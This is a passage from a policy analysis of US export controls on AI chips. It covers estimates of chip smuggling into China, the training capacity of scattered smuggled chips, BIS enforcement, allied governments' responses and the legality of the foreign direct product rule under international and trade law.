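TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and alerted the authorities. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

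BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, the same week it told foundries to presume that advanced chips from unfamiliar designers were controlled. A listing is an administrative decision, so BIS did not have to prove in court how the dies had reached Huawei. The physical evidence that Huawei had TSMC silicon is strong, but the evidence about Sophgo's part in the transfer is less complete.

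Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025, citing unnamed government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Each die provides roughly 0.4 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, so 2 million could provide about 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling. Huawei cannot have got that much computing power from them immediately, because some dies fail during packaging and each finished processor needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases does not include the dies.

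This case shows the FDPR's reach and its dependence on information. TSMC stopped as soon as it learned of the problem, but the dies had already left the factory.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from the chips that leave lawful supply chains and from the chips on sale in China. For the first estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism covering 2024 and 2025. The allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of that, and ten other cases make up the remaining 28,000 or so.

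Epoch AI then adjusts the total down for false reports and for chips that never arrived, and up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. It assumes that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of the smuggled volume, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. These figures imply that about 130,000 H100-equivalents were detected and did reach China. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if the true detection rate were 10%, and only about 165,000 if it were 80%.

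The other calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI runs both models many times and averages the results, giving more weight to the first. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the higher figure, because averaging two distributions with a few very large values raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. The models share some cases and press reports, so the lower bound of 290,000 is probably less reliable than it looks.

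Earlier estimates are similar but provide little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS thought they were probably unreliable. Using wider reporting, it estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI based its dealer model on it.

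| Estimate of smuggled computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Number of simultaneous 10^26 runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for 2024, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 3 |
| ChinaTalk, for 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 14 |
| Epoch AI, alleged cases only | 282,000 | Not given | 9 |
| Epoch AI, full estimate to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 20 |

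The last column divides each central figure by the 32,500 H100s needed for one such run.

### Why scattered chips train less

Those 20 runs would require the smuggled chips to be grouped into 20 well-built clusters, but much of the trade is in far smaller lots. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A company with 300 H100s would need about 27 years to complete 10^26 operations. With 2,000 it would need four years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

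A total based on chip speed doesn't show whether the chips can be used together for one training run. Both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision, which leaves out the connections between chips. Together, a hundred companies with 325 chips each have enough hardware for a 10^26 run in 90 days, but they would have to pool it, connect it and agree on what to train. A smuggler's customers may also have a mixture of chip models and no manufacturer to replace faulty parts.

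Even small lots of chips are useful for fine-tuning existing models, running experiments or answering users' questions, which frees lawfully acquired chips for training. Some buyers, such as the universities described in Yang (2026), *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, may need only modest numbers.

For a limit on the largest training runs, large diversions matter far more than the number of small dealers. If half of the alleged Super Micro shipments reached one buyer, that buyer would have about 70,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 operations in around six weeks. The public record does not show whether the servers ended up together. A single cluster of that size would still fall short of the current frontier. A run of 10^27 operations, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra took, would need about 325,000 H100s for 90 days. That is half of Epoch AI's central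 estimate for all the computing power ever smuggled.

### Signs that the controls bind

Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones, which would not happen if Chinese buyers could get all they wanted at the normal price. Epoch AI puts typical resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the original. In one case a dealer sold about $50 million of hardware for $103 million, and in another $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. A developer paying double gets half as many chips for the same budget. But the controls have limits, since many buyers can afford the premium.

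Demand for smuggled chips rose when lawful supply fell. After the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, dealers sold about $1 billion of Nvidia's more powerful chips there in three months. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* attributes that figure to a Financial Times investigation. Epoch AI converts it to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the restriction, China had lawfully imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Smuggling replaced only part of the lost supply in those three months, and at higher prices.

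Chinese developers have described the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. The report is more persuasive than the interview because it ties the shortage to a specific weakness in a product the company wanted people to use, while Liang had an interest in seeing the controls lifted.

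Early signs suggest that the November 2026 rule is reducing rentals. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, partly because of tighter limits on remote access, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Data centres in Asia are looking for American customers, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 has fallen, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026). Both would follow if Chinese customers were leaving, but Stan's article appeared only six days after the rule took effect. Some of those customers could return through companies that hide their identity.

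### Who enforces the rules

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 to license and enforce controls on every kind of controlled good. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which is more than double that but less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Avellar and Grunewald blame the agency's difficulties on its small budget and outdated technology. BIS has had especially few staff abroad. In 2023, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, through which most of the largest alleged diversions passed.

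Prosecutions have increased despite this. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments say the current administration has charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. They also claim an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration but give no underlying figures. The claim is hard to interpret because Seagate's penalty under President Biden was $300 million on its own, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion.

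The Megaspeed case has also raised doubts about how consistently the US government pursues violations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its investigation and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, claiming that a senior Commerce official had agreed. According to 黃, Commerce officials say the senior official neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered.

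Even successful cases take years. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began in October 2023, and they announced charges 29 months later, which is enough time for nine consecutive 90-day training runs. Prosecution can punish smugglers and deter others, but a country relying on it to enforce a limit would learn of most violations long after the model had been trained.

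## How have allies and partner countries responded?

US prosecutors can charge people who smuggle AI chips, but most of the warehouses, customs posts and data centres involved are in other countries. Those countries' governments can help enforce the controls, negotiate exemptions, write their own rules or refuse to cooperate. The closest US allies openly refused in 1982, when the United States tried to control equipment that European companies were making for the Soviet Union.

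### The Soviet gas pipeline

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. At the time, European companies were building turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences, as he explained in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982). Like the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the extension was partly a claim of authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

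The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the members of the European Economic Community, including Britain, West Germany and France, intended not to comply with the U.S. export controls, for legal and policy reasons. AEG-Telefunken, the parent of a German turbine maker, was at risk of bankruptcy if compliance ended its $265 million pipeline contract. Japan seemed willing to comply, although it stood to lose an oil equipment deal off Sakhalin. In August the European Community (1982) formally called on the United States to withdraw the measure.

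France went further and ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to make and ship its compressors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982). Britain used a blocking law, which forbids compliance with another state's measures. A company under conflicting orders had to break one of them. Dresser's subsidiary obeyed the French government, and the US Commerce Department cut it and another French company off from all American goods, services and technology. Within about a week, the Treasury Secretary called those penalties too sweeping and limited them to oil and gas equipment, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*. He denied that the administration was backing down.

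Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had reached substantial agreement on economic policy towards the Soviet Union. In *Diary Entry* (1982), written four days earlier, Reagan called this agreement more effective than the sanctions. France announced that it was not a party to the agreement, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Saturday November 13, 1982* (Ultimate70s, 1982). A Reagan Library transcript (1982) shows that reporters asked Reagan whether he had caved in, since the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing", and that he rejected the suggestion.

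It is unclear whether the sanctions helped produce the agreement. They gave the Europeans a reason to negotiate, but Secretary of State George Shultz told the National Security Council that the allies had been careful not to discuss the sanctions during the talks. According to minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he said the common ground they had found let them feel they were not negotiating under duress. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had announced that it would produce its own 25-megawatt turbine to rely less on Western suppliers.

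The dispute fits a pattern described in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019), which argues that the United States and Europe have often disagreed about sanctions, even against common adversaries, and that their more recent harmony may be the exception. The companies that stopped selling to Huawei in 2020 were in an easier position than Dresser's subsidiary because their own governments had not ordered them to keep selling.

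### Dutch and Japanese law

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it could not count on foreign manufacturers to stop selling. One American official conceded that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 comparison of allied export laws by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

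The two most important countries to persuade were the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron. Both acted in 2023, reportedly as part of a deal with the United States. In June the Dutch government began requiring licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment that it had not previously controlled. It relied on Article 9 of the European Union's export control regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment under its 1949 foreign trade law.

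Neither government needed new legislation, and each kept the power to decide on its own companies' applications. Both also had to consider Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country would not "just swallow" Dutch alignment with the United States.

Allies could have tried to add the equipment to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. But every member, including Russia, must agree to any addition, and members can usually make additions only once a year. The process can take three years even in favourable conditions, long enough for frontier training compute to grow about 125-fold at its recent rate. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures directed against any particular state. Some members have therefore begun to coordinate informally without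 Russia, an approach called "Wassenaar minus one".

National law can move faster, but Allen and Goldston find that allies lack several of the tools that the United States uses:

- **Foreign-made goods.** No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR. Dutch law can stop ASML from shipping a machine from the Netherlands, but it cannot reach a Korean machine because someone used Dutch technology to make it.
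- **Named companies.** The European Union and its members have no equivalent of the Entity List and have to use sanctions law instead. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but their powers are narrower. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
- **Uses.** Allied end-use controls generally cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the European Union as a possible exception. The United States can require a licence because a customer will make advanced chips, or rent computing power to Chinese companies.
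- **Whole countries.** Only Taiwan has anything like a China-wide control on advanced chips, and CSIS calls it a partial exception.

These gaps matter for a limit on AI training because, if the United States stopped enforcing its November 2026 rule, most allies could not replace it by applying existing law to data centres that serve Chinese customers. They could add AI chips to their national control lists, but those lists would cover only exports from their own territory, and TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan.

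However, Allen and Goldston do not think that missing powers fully explain why allied controls are weaker. Governments also differ in how well they can enforce controls and whether they want to. Taiwan had always had the power to add Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, but it did not do so until June 2025.

### The exemption from the equipment rule

The Dutch and Japanese controls covered fewer items than the American ones, so American officials looked for ways to close the gap. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the officials had told allies they were considering using the FDPR if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. Applying the rule would have let BIS block sales that the Dutch and Japanese governments had approved.

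When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the FDPR to chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the 33 countries listed in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* from most of the new licence requirements. The list includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

A Japanese company that ships a controlled etching machine from Japan to an ordinary chip factory in China does not need a US licence under the main equipment rule, even if the machine is subject to US law. The Japanese government decides whether to allow the shipment. A Taiwanese company shipping a similar machine from Taiwan needs permission from BIS.

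BIS said the 33 exempt countries belonged to multilateral export control groups and had the authority to control the most important equipment, but it did not say that all of them had used that authority. This reasoning also doesn't explain why BIS did not exempt South Korea, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement too. A more plausible explanation is that the Netherlands and Japan had already adopted controls and had companies that China could not easily replace, while BIS gave up almost nothing by exempting countries with little equipment industry, such as Iceland.

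Countries outside the list can also qualify for an exemption from the main equipment rule. BIS does not require a US licence from exporters there if their government controls the same equipment and applies "the same license review policy". A country that controlled every machine but usually approved sales to Chinese chip factories would not qualify. Whether a country qualifies through the list or through its own controls, BIS denies the exemption to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

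Footnote 5, the rule for named Chinese companies and factories, makes finer distinctions between exporters. An exporter in South Korea needs a licence for one category of equipment, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control. A Taiwanese or Malaysian company exporting from home needs one for a much longer list. But a Dutch company exporting from a factory in Malaysia needs one only for the single category, because BIS considers where a company is headquartered. Companies whose governments cooperate therefore benefit from the exemption even when they manufacture elsewhere.

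South Korea also received no exemption for its high-bandwidth memory. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for sales to Chinese companies, and exporters would still need a US licence even if South Korea imposed its own control.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would add a deadline to this kind of pressure. If allies did not align their equipment controls with American ones within a fixed period, the United States would apply its own controls to companies in those countries. The deadline would make the threat more credible, but it would also reduce the freedom BIS now has to accept Dutch or Japanese laws that differ from its own rules.

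### Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule

Six weeks after the equipment rule, BIS sorted countries quite differently when it decided, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which ones could buy AI chips without a national cap.

| Countries | Equipment rule, December 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Netherlands, Germany | Exempt | In the allied group |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Not exempt | In the allied group |
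| Poland, Switzerland | Exempt | Capped |
| Singapore, Malaysia | Not exempt | Capped |

BIS wanted one rule to get governments with equipment makers to control sales to China, and the other to put large clusters of chips in countries it trusted to keep them secure. Polish officials must have found this distinction hard to appreciate, since BIS gave Poland, a member of NATO and the European Union, the same cap as India.

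The allied group included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the restrictions on the other 17. They said the European Union should be able to buy American AI chips without limits, and that it was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also conflicted with the European single market, in which goods move freely between members, because a company could have needed a US licence to move its own AI chips from Berlin to Warsaw.

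These objections had some effect, or at least matched the next administration's view. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It also cited the burden on American companies, so diplomacy may not have been the deciding factor.

### Singapore's offer of inspections

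The November 2026 rule sets a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts American companies' data centres but generally not local ones. The rule could therefore leave American operators with most of the region's new computing power, which gives host governments a commercial reason to negotiate.

Singapore's ministries said the next morning that they were studying the rule and talking to American officials and affected companies. In a statement reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to circumvent other nations' laws, including export controls. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met US Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler that day. The two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology,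 according to CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore were using advanced chips. He also said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore passed through the country only on paper or in transit, and that Singapore could manage the rule's effects, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that he later said Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls.

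American inspectors need the host government's consent, so Wong's offer would make Singapore more useful to a verification system than a country that only told its companies to comply. But the offer covers cases where the United States has concerns, and Wong did not describe regular inspections or measurement of training runs.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case involving Super Micro servers (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). This is only Singapore's account, but if it is accurate, Singapore was offering the United States more access than it had received.

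On 1 December US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation and said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." He did not announce an exemption. Several agencies may need to agree to any deal, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

### Malaysia's conditional acceptance

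Malaysia has more to lose. It attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment from 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it attracted RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing. Mustaffa (2026) points out in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that some of these projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies.

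Two days after BIS released the rule for public inspection, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centres in Malaysia should comply with it. The government planned to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. Tan reports that the government was also preparing an advisory on companies blacklisted by the United States. Johari wanted clarification on how the licences would work and on services to third parties. He also wanted evidence that data-centre tenants had illegally re-exported chips, because Malaysia had received none and, he said, could not "simply accuse" anyone.

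Malaysia was already considering its own controls before the rule appeared. On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give Malaysia information that BIS cannot demand from companies outside its licensing system. Malaysia would then decide what to share with the United States or anyone else.

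On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export chips they make there only to the United States. But it would not accept similar conditions on Chinese or other foreign companies, or any ban on their investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He mentioned a $15 billion Google project as one reason to keep American investors satisfied.

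The condition Anwar described is not in the November 2026 rule, which does not require companies to send chips made in Malaysia to the United States. He may have been describing a separate demand in trade negotiations or explaining the rule loosely. His remarks show that he wants to protect Chinese investment, but not that Malaysia will refuse to cooperate with the rule.

### Thailand and Indonesia

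Thailand's vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule and would scrutinise companies more closely, especially data centres. She told CNBC that Thailand did not want to become a hub for moving American goods to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia was more cautious, saying only that it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect operations and investment.

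Indonesia had already helped the United States in practice. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local office and found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there. A government can therefore help with a particular investigation without endorsing the American rule behind it.

All these statements came within about two weeks of the rule, before any government knew how BIS would handle licence applications. Governments' positions will face a harder test around the February 2027 licensing deadline if a data centre has to give up a large Chinese customer.

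### Offers as well as threats

The United States has also tried to make cooperation attractive. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and the countries they want to supply. Selected projects can get help from federal lenders and diplomats, but they must still comply with export controls.

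Under a programme like this, a country that depends on American companies for its chips, cloud services and financing has a strong reason to keep those companies' licences in good standing. The US government also gains an interest in larger sales, and an official who has promised a country more AI chips may hesitate to cut it off over a suspected violation.

A training limit depends more on the conditions attached to a sale than on the size of the subsidy. The United States could offer faster licences to data centres that accept inspections and report how much computing power each customer uses. Singapore's talks with the United States on trusted access could produce such an arrangement, but the two governments have not published any terms.

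### What predicts the response

With so few cases, no single factor can explain every response, but three seem to matter.

A government is more likely to adopt its own controls if it has a law it can use and a domestic company whose exports are worth restricting. The Netherlands and Japan had both, and by adopting their own controls they kept authority over licensing. Singapore and Malaysia do not make the chips that pass through them, so they have less to offer as partners in export control. They can still provide inspections, customs records and supervision of data centres, and both have taken steps to do so.

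A government's response also depends on how much its own country would lose. In 1982 the United States wanted European companies to abandon existing contracts for a pipeline that their countries needed, and most of the governments refused. In 2023 it wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict future sales of advanced equipment to China, but their companies could still sell many less advanced machines there. Malaysia is somewhere in between, because its data centres need American chips and some also need Chinese customers.

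Allies' responses also seem to depend on how the United States makes its demand. France issued its order to Dresser after the United States had claimed authority over a company on French soil without French agreement. In the chip dispute, American officials left room for a deal by exempting countries whose own laws could impose similar controls. But the two disputes differed in many other ways, including how far the allies shared American fears about the target country.

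American officials can argue that allies would have done much less without pressure. Japan's law was more than 70 years old and the European regulation dated from 2021, but neither Japan nor the Netherlands used them to restrict this equipment until after the American controls of October 2022. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not simply buy from "Japan or Korea or the Europeans". Waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on controls would have given Russia a veto, because Russia is a member and decisions require consensus.

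The timing supports this argument but does not show which kind of pressure worked. The Dutch and Japanese controls came a year before the reported threat to use the FDPR, so ordinary diplomacy and the two countries' own security concerns may have been enough to produce them. The threat probably had more influence on later steps.

In most of these cases, the United States asked other countries to restrict what a third country could buy or use. It had much less success when it tried to cap its allies' own computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Poland and 16 other members of the European Union, and the European Commission objected on their behalf before the rule had taken effect.

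## Is the rule lawful, and what does it cost in legitimacy?

The European Commission objected to the AI Diffusion Rule mainly on economic grounds. A government can also object that the United States has no right to regulate a sale between two foreign companies. Whether it has that right depends on international rules about jurisdiction, trade treaties and the US statute that gives BIS its powers. Other governments can see even a lawful rule as unfair, and may then refuse to help enforce it or build on it.

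### Grounds for applying law abroad

Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding, allows a state to regulate conduct abroad only if the state has a genuine connection to that conduct. *Out of Control*, Teter's 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, lists the accepted connections, using a summary by the American Law Institute. The table applies the main ones to the earlier example of a Canadian company that designs an AI chip, has TSMC make it in Taiwan and sells it to a cloud provider in Malaysia.

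| Ground | Connection required | The Canadian chip |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, property or conduct inside the state | Nothing happens in the United States |
| Nationality | Conduct by the state's own nationals or residents | The designer, factory and buyer are all foreign |
| Effects | A substantial effect inside the state | Hard to show for a single sale |
| Protection | Conduct directed against the state's security or a similar fundamental interest | Possible if the chip could help a hostile military |
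| Universal concern | Certain offences that concern every state | Selling a chip is not one of them |

Territorial jurisdiction would justify a narrower rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop an American machine from leaving the country, or make the buyer agree to limits on its use. But the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also applies to machines that companies build in Singapore with American technology, and to machines that foreign factories bought before BIS wrote the current restrictions.

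The nationality ground would cover the Canadian chip if goods carried the nationality of the technology behind them. The European Community rejected that idea during the 1982 pipeline dispute, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality. Ships and aircraft have a nationality because a state registers them and takes some responsibility for them, but no state does this for a chip. The idea would also give many chips several nationalities. TSMC uses Dutch lithography machines, so the Netherlands could claim authority over the same sale to Malaysia and reach the opposite decision.

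Teter says jurisdiction based on effects requires a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable link between the sale and the harm, and considers the FDPR's chains of cause and effect too speculative. This argument is weaker against a rule on very large clusters, because their uses are easier to foresee. Even then, someone would have to train a model and misuse it before anyone in the United States was harmed.

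That leaves the protective ground, which the US government relies on. It traditionally covers acts such as spying, counterfeiting a state's currency and lying to its consular officials. Selling computer hardware bears little resemblance to these, although supplying an enemy's weapons laboratory is closer. This ground bases jurisdiction on the threat to the United States, so the use of American technology adds little to the legal case, since a Huawei processor made entirely with Chinese machines could do the same harm in that laboratory. The FDPR's technology condition matters more in practice, because it limits the rule to manufacturers that BIS can pressure.

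Lawyers disagree about whether the protective ground is enough. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, a post on the Conflict of Laws blog, argues that applying US export controls to foreign companies abroad through the FDPR appears to violate customary law. A more moderate position is that security can justify the rule in principle, provided the United States explains what threat it addresses each time it uses the rule. Voetelink (2022) describes the United States as without doubt the most active state in applying export controls to foreigners abroad, but American practice alone cannot settle the question, because customary law depends on what states in general do and accept.

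### Dangerous goods and dangerous buyers

Teter argues that the versions of the FDPR limited to particular goods are defensible, but that the Entity List versions probably violate international law or soon will. International courts rarely second-guess a state's judgement about its own security. By listing AI chips above a stated performance, BIS identifies the goods it considers dangerous, and Teter expects a court to defer to that choice even if the control affects many buyers. On this argument, § 734.9(h), the version best suited to a training limit, also has a firmer legal basis than the Entity List versions.

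Footnotes 1 and 4 of the Entity List, by contrast, cover almost any product made with the listed technology. In one of Teter's examples, a company sells a French robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese electronics firm. The sale could need a US licence if the simple chips inside the vacuum cleaner came from a factory with American equipment, although other customers can buy it freely. Similarly, no specific entry on the control list covered the hard drives that Seagate sold to Huawei. Teter infers that US officials do not consider such products dangerous, because they could easily have added them to the control list.

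The US government could reply that the danger lies in the buyer. Teter accepts that the government could ban the sale of anything useful to a missile manufacturer. If courts should defer to BIS's judgement about which chips are dangerous, it is not obvious why they should defer less to its judgement about which companies are. Ordinary hard drives can store surveillance records, and officials cannot list every ordinary product that a particular company might misuse. This reply is fairly convincing for Huawei, but less so as the list grows to include hundreds of companies, many with large civilian businesses.

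Teter also overstates the case against Footnote 5. The footnote covers many kinds of chipmaking equipment but not consumer goods, so it resembles the versions of the rule that Teter defends.

An international training limit could give the Entity List versions of the rule a better justification, because BIS would be cutting off a company for exceeding a known limit rather than on a general suspicion about its activities. But the company's own government would first have to accept that the limit applied.

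### The security exception in trade law

Trade treaties raise a separate problem. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to restrict most exports through bans, quotas or licences. Article XXI makes an exception for any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall into one of a few categories, which include measures relating to nuclear materials or military supplies and measures taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations.

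A WTO panel interpreted this exception in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods in transit. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security decisions. The panel accepted that members can generally define their own essential security interests, but it decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It also required members to act in good faith. A member cannot escape its obligations by relabelling a trade interest as a security interest, and its measures must be at least a plausible way to protect its security. Russia passed this test and won the case.

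US chip controls would probably be found lawful for some sales. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, an account in the American Journal of International Law, reports that BIS justified the October 2022 controls by citing the use of advanced computing in military planning, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. A sale to a Chinese weapons laboratory fits the category for military supplies. A sale to a Malaysian data centre with commercial Chinese customers is a harder case, and the United States might have to argue that its rivalry with China amounts to an emergency. A panel could also ask whether the real aim was commercial, since the controls are part of a wider strategy that includes keeping the United States ahead in chip technology.

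China filed a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022. The complaint opened consultations, the stage before a panel hears a case. No panel has published a ruling.

### Why no court is likely to decide

A WTO ruling against the United States would probably have no legal effect. The United States could suspend the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. In January 2023 the United States appealed panel rulings that rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs, and those rulings have been suspended ever since.

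The International Court of Justice could consider whether the FDPR violates another state's sovereignty, but only if the United States agreed. It withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, in response to a case brought by Nicaragua. In American courts, the US government is immune from lawsuits by foreign states unless it consents, and Congress has barred private parties from suing federal agencies for breaking WTO agreements.

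A challenge in another country's courts is more realistic, though Teter does not discuss it. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver equipment meant for the Soviet Union despite the US embargo. The court found that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale. A foreign chip buyer could sue its supplier in the same way, but a judgment would bind only those two companies and would not stop BIS from cutting off the supplier.

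### What US law says about unilateral controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers over "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners move them. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress warned that controls the United States adopts alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere. It said the government should limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. Congress also told officials to consider how controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness.

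Teter reads these provisions together with an old principle of American law that judges should interpret an unclear statute so that it does not conflict with international law. On that reading, goods are subject to US jurisdiction only when international law allows it, and BIS cannot extend its own powers by rewriting the FDPR. The argument is reasonable, but BIS has a good answer. A version of the FDPR had existed for nearly 60 years when Congress passed the Act, so Congress presumably expected the Act to cover some foreign-made goods. It is less clear how far Congress expected BIS to go, because the Huawei version came two years later.

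In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) reads the Act more broadly, arguing that policymakers deliberately left agencies room to interpret it expansively and that courts tend to uphold export decisions. In a 2022 case about an Entity List decision, a federal appeals court in Washington relied on a clause that lets the Commerce Department take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless another law forbids it. Teter thinks the court read this clause too broadly. BIS still cites the clause as part of its authority, most recently in November 2026.

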